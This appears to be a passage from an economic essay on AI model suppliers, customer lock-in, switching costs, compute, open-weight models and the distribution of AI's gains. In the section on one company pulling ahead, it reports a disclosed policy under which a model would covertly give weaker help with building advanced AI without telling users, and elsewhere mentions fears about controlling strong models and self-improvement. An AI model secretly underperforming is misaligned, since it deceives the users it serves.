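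In the second period, both companies charge the low fee and are as open as possible. The firm therefore stays if the value of its private experience, k · Q₁, is at least that of the published material, η₁.

The company can plan for this in three ways, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest (charge a lot now and let the customer go), Defend (charge a lot but publish little, so that leaving is hard) and Dominate (charge little, so that the customer builds up experience and stays). The table applies their formulas to one of their illustrations, with c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5, revenue of 5 per unit of use and a maximum openness of 1.5.

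| Strength of learning (k) | Company's best plan | Fee | Openness | Firm's first-period effort | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Firm leaves |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Firm stays |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Firm stays |

The last row is a warning to buyers that a company might offer a low price and generous free tools because it expects customers to become tied to its model, even though these look like signs of fierce competition. Xu and colleagues caution that an outsider can't tell whether that is the reason from prices and tools alone, since a better model or good marketing could produce the same pattern.

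In this theory, a rule meant to help customers can also backfire, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. Suppose the government requires full openness when k is 0.26. The company can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee now and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. The firm's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while its second-period effort rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. The total benefit to companies and users falls by about 3%.

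With these numbers, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range studied. At lower values the rule does no harm. The trap can also disappear if the firm's experience is useful with other models. The theory assumes that the two models are equally capable and that the firm ignores future lock-in when it decides how much work to do, but a firm that plans ahead has more choice.

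### Why the plan may not work

Customers are wary of suppliers that become competitors. In 홍's *AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다* (2026), a Korean newspaper column, Christian Catalini recalls that Walmart told some technology suppliers in 2017 to keep their work off Amazon's cloud. Walmart didn't want to fund its most dangerous rival, though it had no complaint about the service. Catalini thinks model companies will meet the same reaction as they move into finance, law and medicine. Walmart's suppliers needed another cloud company, but a firm worried about its model supplier can run an open-weight model itself. Catalini expects most corporate spending on AI to go eventually to specialised systems that customers control, and much of it to pay for computers, data and integration instead of model fees.

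Despite that distrust, OpenAI and Anthropic still receive most of what companies spend on models. Some customers may also have little say in which supplier they use. DeployCo's investment and consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses, and Axios expected the private equity firms to be the ventures' first users. A firm whose owner also holds shares in its supplier may not bargain hard over the right to leave.

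Consultancies and software companies already have the customer relationships that the ventures need. In *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, Lichtenberg (2026) described Anthropic's venture as a direct competitor to the largest consulting firms. But Anthropic leaves its biggest customers to partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, and aims the venture at community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems. Smaller consultancies therefore have more reason to worry than the largest ones.

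OpenAI also depends on firms it might compete with. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini have invested in DeployCo, and IBM's consultants will install OpenAI's models for their own clients, according to *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026). Microsoft is harder to compete with because it can add AI to software that customers already use when they next renew. Narayanan and Kapur think model companies are most vulnerable at this layer.

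The ventures are also still small. 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* relays a Wall Street Journal report that DeployCo had hundreds of engineers but was still choosing its first customers after it bought Northslope. A project usually takes one to five engineers and lasts months to years, so 300 engineers in teams of three could serve 100 customers at a time. The Information reported that the ventures were still working out how to charge and how to hire enough engineers.

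Their best-known result so far came from OpenAI's own engineering team. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer suggested a new design in which some agents check the work of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is also a founding partner of DeployCo, so it has a reason to praise the work. Even so, the case suggests that the bank knew more about credit than about building with agents, which is evidence against the view that domain expertise is all a firm needs.

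### What a professional firm can do

BCG advises companies that want to use these products without becoming dependent on one supplier to "own the content, rent the containers". For the adviser's firm, the content would be its instruction files, records of corrections, old cases for testing new models, and rules on who may approve what. The firm should store these in its own systems, in formats that any model can read, and put a senior adviser in charge of keeping them current. The model can then draft and reason while the firm's own software enforces the limits. BCG also suggests using the smallest model that does a job well enough, with a stronger model or a person as backup, which gives staff practice with several suppliers.

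BCG says one sign that a firm is becoming too dependent on one supplier is that staff can't explain a decision except by pointing to the model. Another is that managers start planning around what the model does well instead of what the business needs. BCG has interests on both sides, since it sells this kind of advice and belongs to a network of consultancies in which OpenAI is investing $150 million.

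Contracts usually concentrate on who can see the firm's data, but Catalini points out that a supplier that stores nothing can still raise prices, withdraw a model, tighten its rules or launch a competing product. A professional firm should therefore ask for:

- a complete export of its instructions, agent memory, logs and customised settings, in a format it can use elsewhere
- support for open protocols that connect agents to other software, such as the Model Context Protocol
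- several months' notice before the supplier raises prices, withdraws a model or ends the contract, including after a change of owner
- no minimum spending commitment that lasts longer than the firm would want to stay
- if it pays by outcome, a written definition of the result, an agreed way to measure it and a cap on the fee

A sole practitioner can't negotiate most of this, but can choose products that already allow exports and keep a separate copy of everything.

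The firm can then estimate what a switch would cost. Suppose its 50 advisers write 7,500 reports and spend $150,000 on tokens a year. The figures below are assumptions, including staff time at $150 an hour.

| Cost of changing supplier | Unprepared firm | Prepared firm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instruction files | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Reconnecting accounts and document systems | $50,000 | $10,000 |
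| Checking 200 old cases with the new model | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Slower work while staff adjust | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Prepaid credits lost | $25,000 | nothing |
| Total | $240,000 | $100,000 |

Spread over three years, the cost of switching suppliers is $80,000 a year for an unprepared firm and about $33,000 for a prepared one. If a rival offers an equally good model for $150,000 a year, the current supplier could charge the unprepared firm up to 53% more than the rival before switching would save the firm money, but the prepared firm only 22% more. Preparation therefore protects the firm from up to $47,000 a year in extra charges. If preparing costs $15,000 a year, it is worthwhile when the firm sees at least a one-in-three chance that the supplier will raise its price as far as it can.

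The line for slower work is the hardest to guess. Xu and colleagues suggest giving new tasks to teams that have had different amounts of practice with the current model, and having each team use both that model and a rival's. If the more experienced team is also faster with the rival's model, its knowledge will still be useful after a switch.

On this estimate, lock-in would have to be much stronger to change who gains from AI. The 7,500 reports bring a gain of $6.6 million a year, so a supplier that takes an extra $80,000 gets about 1% of it. To get a third, the supplier would have to charge another $2.2 million a year, and leaving would have to cost the firm $6.6 million. That is $132,000 for each adviser, or 22 weeks of full-time work. A drafting tool could hardly create that much lock-in, but a digital worker might if it had run the practice for years while the firm kept no records of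 its own and trained no juniors.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have studied some of these risks. Xu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which stressed the obstacles to switching models and the need for systems that work together. They also cite a January 2025 staff study by America's Federal Trade Commission of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and similar deals. The study found that the deals differed widely in ownership, revenue sharing, control and exclusive rights, so the risk to competition probably differs between them.

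Narayanan and Kapur think both authorities have concentrated on the lower layers, such as chips, data centres and models, and should look harder at the products and services built on them. They want standards for connecting systems, rules on switching suppliers and clearer information about switching costs, all in place before customers are too locked in to their suppliers for the rules to help.

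The openness trap shows that the type of rule matters. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require model companies to document and disclose some information, but this doesn't necessarily help a firm move what it has built. A right to take its instructions, agent memory and logs to a rival model company would directly reduce the $240,000 that the adviser's firm faces, without requiring any company to publish its model. By the same theory, though, a company that expects to lose the customer sooner may charge more at the start.

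## What could overturn the answer

The adviser's tokens are cheap because several companies sell models good enough for her work, and her clients still pay her because no model yet does the whole job. She would pay more if companies stopped releasing open-weight models, if the best models were no longer for sale, if compute stayed scarce, or if one company got far ahead of its rivals. She would lose her clients if a model could do the whole job without her.

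### Fewer open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for a closed one. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares them to generic drugs, which push drug companies to cut the price of old medicines and earn their money from new ones. But Alderson thinks the supply is already shrinking. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of its newer Muse Spark models. Alibaba offers some models first, or only, as a paid service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. DeepSeek, by contrast, has loosened its licence. Because these companies need to make money and training is getting more expensive, Alderson can imagine only a handful of developers surviving, perhaps after the Chinese state merges its own, as it did with its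 train makers.

So far, strong models have kept coming. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so if releases stopped, the existing models would still limit what companies can charge. In the earlier example, an open-weight model left the adviser $745 better off per report. If no better one appeared, a closed model could cost up to $305 per report if it saved her seven hours, or $605 if it saved nine. She would keep her $745, but the gains from later improvements would go to the model companies, provided they didn't undercut one another.

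Raschka's count of how many days the best open-weight model trails the best closed one stood at 93 on 3 December. It would be worrying if the count kept rising through two or three new closed models with no open-weight release to bring it down. Licences matter too, because most customers use open-weight models through hosting companies. A developer that published its weights but forbade others to sell access to them could remove most of the pressure on prices.

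### Models that outsiders can't buy

Governments can take a model off the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month set out a voluntary scheme giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. In February, the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of government contracts, as Grogan recounts.

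For 19 days, firms that relied on either model had to use something else. If the next best model saved the adviser five hours on a report instead of six, she would have lost $150 a report, which is bearable. A software company whose agents could no longer finish long jobs would have lost much more.

Model companies may also choose to hold models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think the companies' ability to control their strongest models is falling dangerously far behind what the models can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models...* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff are debating whether to keep such models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful ones.

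The narrower products would matter most to experts, because a company that won't sell a model can still sell the work the model does. If a company's internal model could write a valuation in a few minutes and no model on the market was nearly as good, the company could sell reports to the adviser's clients for less than she charges, and she couldn't buy the model to compete.

But the companies have strong reasons to keep selling their models. Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $895 billion, and a model without customers brings in no revenue to pay them. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that a country gains more from reorganising its work around the models it can already get than from having the newest ones. That is probably true if the available models are a few months behind, but much less so if they are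 several years behind.

The answer could change if access starts to depend on who the buyer is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If such restrictions spread to law, finance or whole countries, approved firms would gain at the expense of their competitors.

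### A lasting shortage of compute

Competition pushes prices down to cost only if sellers have the capacity to serve more customers. The adviser saves $900 on a job, and the four bookkeepers save $300 each. If sellers have enough compute for only one of the five jobs, the price has to rise to at least $300 before the bookkeepers drop out, so the adviser keeps at most $600. A shortage therefore reduces her gain, but people who would save less lose access to the model altogether.

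Nishball and colleagues expect a shortage of compute to protect the model companies' margins, while Narayanan and Kapur think new data centres and better algorithms will end the shortage. Anthropic's third quarter showed how expensive extra compute can be, but the price of a model of a given quality fell steeply over the same summer, so the shortage hasn't stopped competition so far.

Anthropic's presentation to investors supports the point about algorithms. In the transcript that Willison (2026) extracted, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train the same model on fewer chips. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of compute do the work of 100. Brown also says that an Anthropic model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, when moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. If moving becomes that easy,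 buyers will depend less on any one chip maker. But such savings don't necessarily reduce demand for chips, because people may use many more tokens if tokens are cheaper.

The compute shortage will probably be over when compute rented at short notice costs less than compute under a multi-year contract. In November, Anthropic said that short-term compute cost significantly more.

### One company out of reach

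If one company's models began to improve themselves, its lead could grow until its rivals' models were no longer a substitute, and it could charge more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without help from people. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable, but that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

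Anthropic's prospectus describes this as a plan as well as a risk. Mowshowitz read the October version as saying that "closing the loop" in this way is the core of the business, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The November amendment added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on when more capable models need stronger safeguards. That estimate depends on future models. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, notes that Anthropic hasn't designated any current model as having met the threshold, and that it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations without meaningful human supervision. Anthropic also admitted that it had not noticed an earlier acceleration in its research in time, according to IT之家's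 *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

IT之家 also reports the sceptics' reply that a prospectus is partly an advertisement. Companies list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic had little to lose by including the warning. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, accepts the evidence on coding but thinks it shows only that AI is a useful tool for programmers. He thinks matching everything a person can do will take new ideas as well as faster code.

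Even if AI greatly speeds up research, one company's lead grows only if AI speeds up its discoveries more than it speeds up rivals' copying. Suppose a company makes one discovery a month, each of which makes its compute go 10% further, and its rivals copy each discovery six months later. The company is always six discoveries ahead, so its compute goes 1.1⁶, or 1.77, times as far as theirs. If AI doubles the pace to two discoveries a month, the company is twelve ahead and the ratio rises to 3.14. If AI also helps the rivals copy each discovery in three months, the ratio falls back to 1.77.

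Narayanan and Kapur doubt that any company will gain a runaway lead, but they leave the full argument to a longer paper. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier and adopted each major training method at nearly the same time. More than one company is also speeding up its research with AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from about $150 a day in July to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison describes.

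A leading company could also slow its rivals down. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with building advanced models, without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and dropped the policy after researchers protested. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, proposed the reverse rule for anyone who wants to slow AI self-improvement. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could use it for that.

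The clearest sign would be rivals taking longer to match a new top model. In September, Anthropic overtook OpenAI's Astra in less than three weeks. If the leader kept its place for a year, buyers would have to plan for a single seller.

### Work that needs no expert

In mathematics, models now produce proofs that experts had sought for decades. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and proof-checking software accepted a formal version. People contributed more to *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers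 can solve certain problems. An Anthropic model produced the proof, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

OpenAI's models also built on earlier human work when they proved that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined. Five outside experts accepted the proof, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited that work. Experts can evidently supply essential knowledge without getting money or credit for it.

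In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. The model got 49 final answers right, for under $3 each on average, and found errors in some of the human solutions. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The physicists chose the problems and defined them precisely enough to have one answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to all five targets tested. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* puts the success rate at about one in nine, so a design is worth little until a laboratory has tested it.

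Experts could lose without the model companies gaining much. A day's calculation would cost $1,200 at the physicist's advising rate of $150 an hour, but the model does it for $3. If several companies sell models that can do this, whoever needs the calculation keeps nearly all of the difference. The physicist loses a day's paid work, and the model company earns a few dollars.

These fields suit models partly because others can check the results. Proof-checking software can test a proof, and a laboratory can test a protein, but there is no such test for a valuation. For advisers, the sign that the answer is changing would be banks accepting, and insurers covering, reports that no professional has signed.

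### Power as well as profit

If experts are no longer needed, they could lose influence as well as income. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They start from the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. A government that lives on oil has less reason to pay for schools and roads or listen to complaints than one that lives on taxes from work, because its revenue depends less on people being productive. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace workers to have the same effect on governments and companies.

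Some people expect firms to replace staff with AI from the bottom up, starting with entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a shortfall in young workers that is consistent with this first step, but also with less alarming explanations.

Norway weakens the analogy. It was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil and has used the money well, so the outcome may depend on the institutions a country has when the wealth arrives. Drago and Laine accept this, which is partly why they want to strengthen democratic institutions early. The argument also requires AI to replace most workers. As long as models make experts more productive rather than replace them, governments still depend on taxing their earnings.

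*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) argues that the economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong that wealth inequality has always tended to grow without redistribution, but that he will be right once AI and robots can do people's work. Until now, machines have needed workers, so when a country built more machines, each extra one added less, workers became relatively scarce, and wages rose. If machines can replace workers entirely, this no longer limits the share of income that goes to the machines' owners.

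Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 if capital and labour are complements and above 1 if they are substitutes. The table illustrates this with a standard formula. A country starts with 35% of income going to capital, then multiplies its capital by ten while its workforce stays the same.

| | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1.5 times as high | 3.1 times as high |
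| Share going to owners of capital | falls from 35% to 5% | rises from 35% to 63% |
| Wages | 2.1 times as high | 1.8 times as high |

Wages rise in both cases. In the right-hand column, workers are better off but own a shrinking share of a much richer economy, which matters if wealth brings political influence. Wages could fall if machines became perfect substitutes for workers, because a worker would then earn no more than the cost of running a machine to do the same job.

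The main economic counterargument is that some work will stay human because customers want a person to do it, and that this work will become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. A small amount of necessary human work can keep workers' share of income high. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz argues that Trammell and Patel are too optimistic, because they assume that people would keep control of AI and that property rights would survive in an economy that no longer needed people. Workers' share of national income is worth watching, though it responds slowly and also changes for other reasons.

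### Attackers can use the models too

Making AI widely available also helps attackers, who can buy or download it too. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

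Some attackers use resold access, so ending the publication of weights would remove only one of their routes. But a model company can close an account when it detects misuse, whereas a developer can't take back published weights. This permanence protects the adviser from a price rise, but it also means a criminal can't be cut off.

An expert should deduct the extra risk of a data breach from her gain. If a breach would cost her $50,000 and its yearly likelihood has risen from 1% to 3%, the extra cost averages $1,000 a year. AI saves her $880 on each of 150 reports, or $132,000 a year, so the risk hardly changes her result. The same reasoning could give a different answer for a hospital or a power grid, where one successful attack could harm many people who never used the model.

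### What governments could do

Garicano and Saa-Requejo want Europe and other middle powers to pool their money and talent in a shared open-weight model. The model would be one or two steps behind the best, but it would keep the market competitive and provide a fallback if suppliers rationed access or locked customers in. They think this is affordable because Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, yet private investors put only $12.4 billion into AI in China in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure probably leaves out much of what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own funds, so a shared model may cost more than it suggests.

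A shared model would work as insurance against price increases. Suppose the member countries' firms spend $100 billion a year on models, and in any year there is a one-in-ten chance that suppliers could otherwise raise prices by half. A shared model that prevented this would save $5 billion a year on average, so it would be worth funding if it cost less than that. In a comment on the essay, a co-author of an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory doubted strategies that rely on open models, because Chinese ones seemed to be falling further behind. Another reader thought the essay supported the opposite conclusion, that if competition makes models cheap anyway, Europe should support firms that use them instead of paying to compete in building them. A shared model would also need scarce chips, and attackers could download it.

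Portability rules, which would let a firm take its instructions and records to another supplier, cost governments much less. They would have helped firms that lost a model in June 2026 switch faster. But they help only if there is another good supplier to switch to, so they can't replace competition between models.

Taxes and public ownership would matter most if competition failed. Under Peterson's stricter assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would together produce about $700 billion of cash a year by the mid-2030s. A 10% public stake would entitle the public to $70 billion a year, or about $200 for each American. Split among everyone in the world, the same money would come to less than $9 each, and countries without a model company have no obvious way to claim a share. If profits were thin, a stake would bring in little, but more of the gain would already have reached users. A stake might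 not bring much control, since the founders' share at Anthropic carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

Trammell and Patel favour a highly progressive tax on capital, which they think would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their wealth to a country without it. Drago and Laine put more weight on spreading AI that makes ordinary people more productive, because a government can withdraw payments that people depend on. They have since founded Workshop Labs, which builds personal AI models, so they have a commercial interest in that remedy.

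A capital tax could also come too early. While machines and workers are still complements, as in the left-hand column of the table, most of the benefit of extra machines goes to wages, so a tax that discouraged investment would hurt the workers it was meant to protect. Governments could avoid some of that harm by passing the tax now and raising its rate only if workers' share of national income fell.
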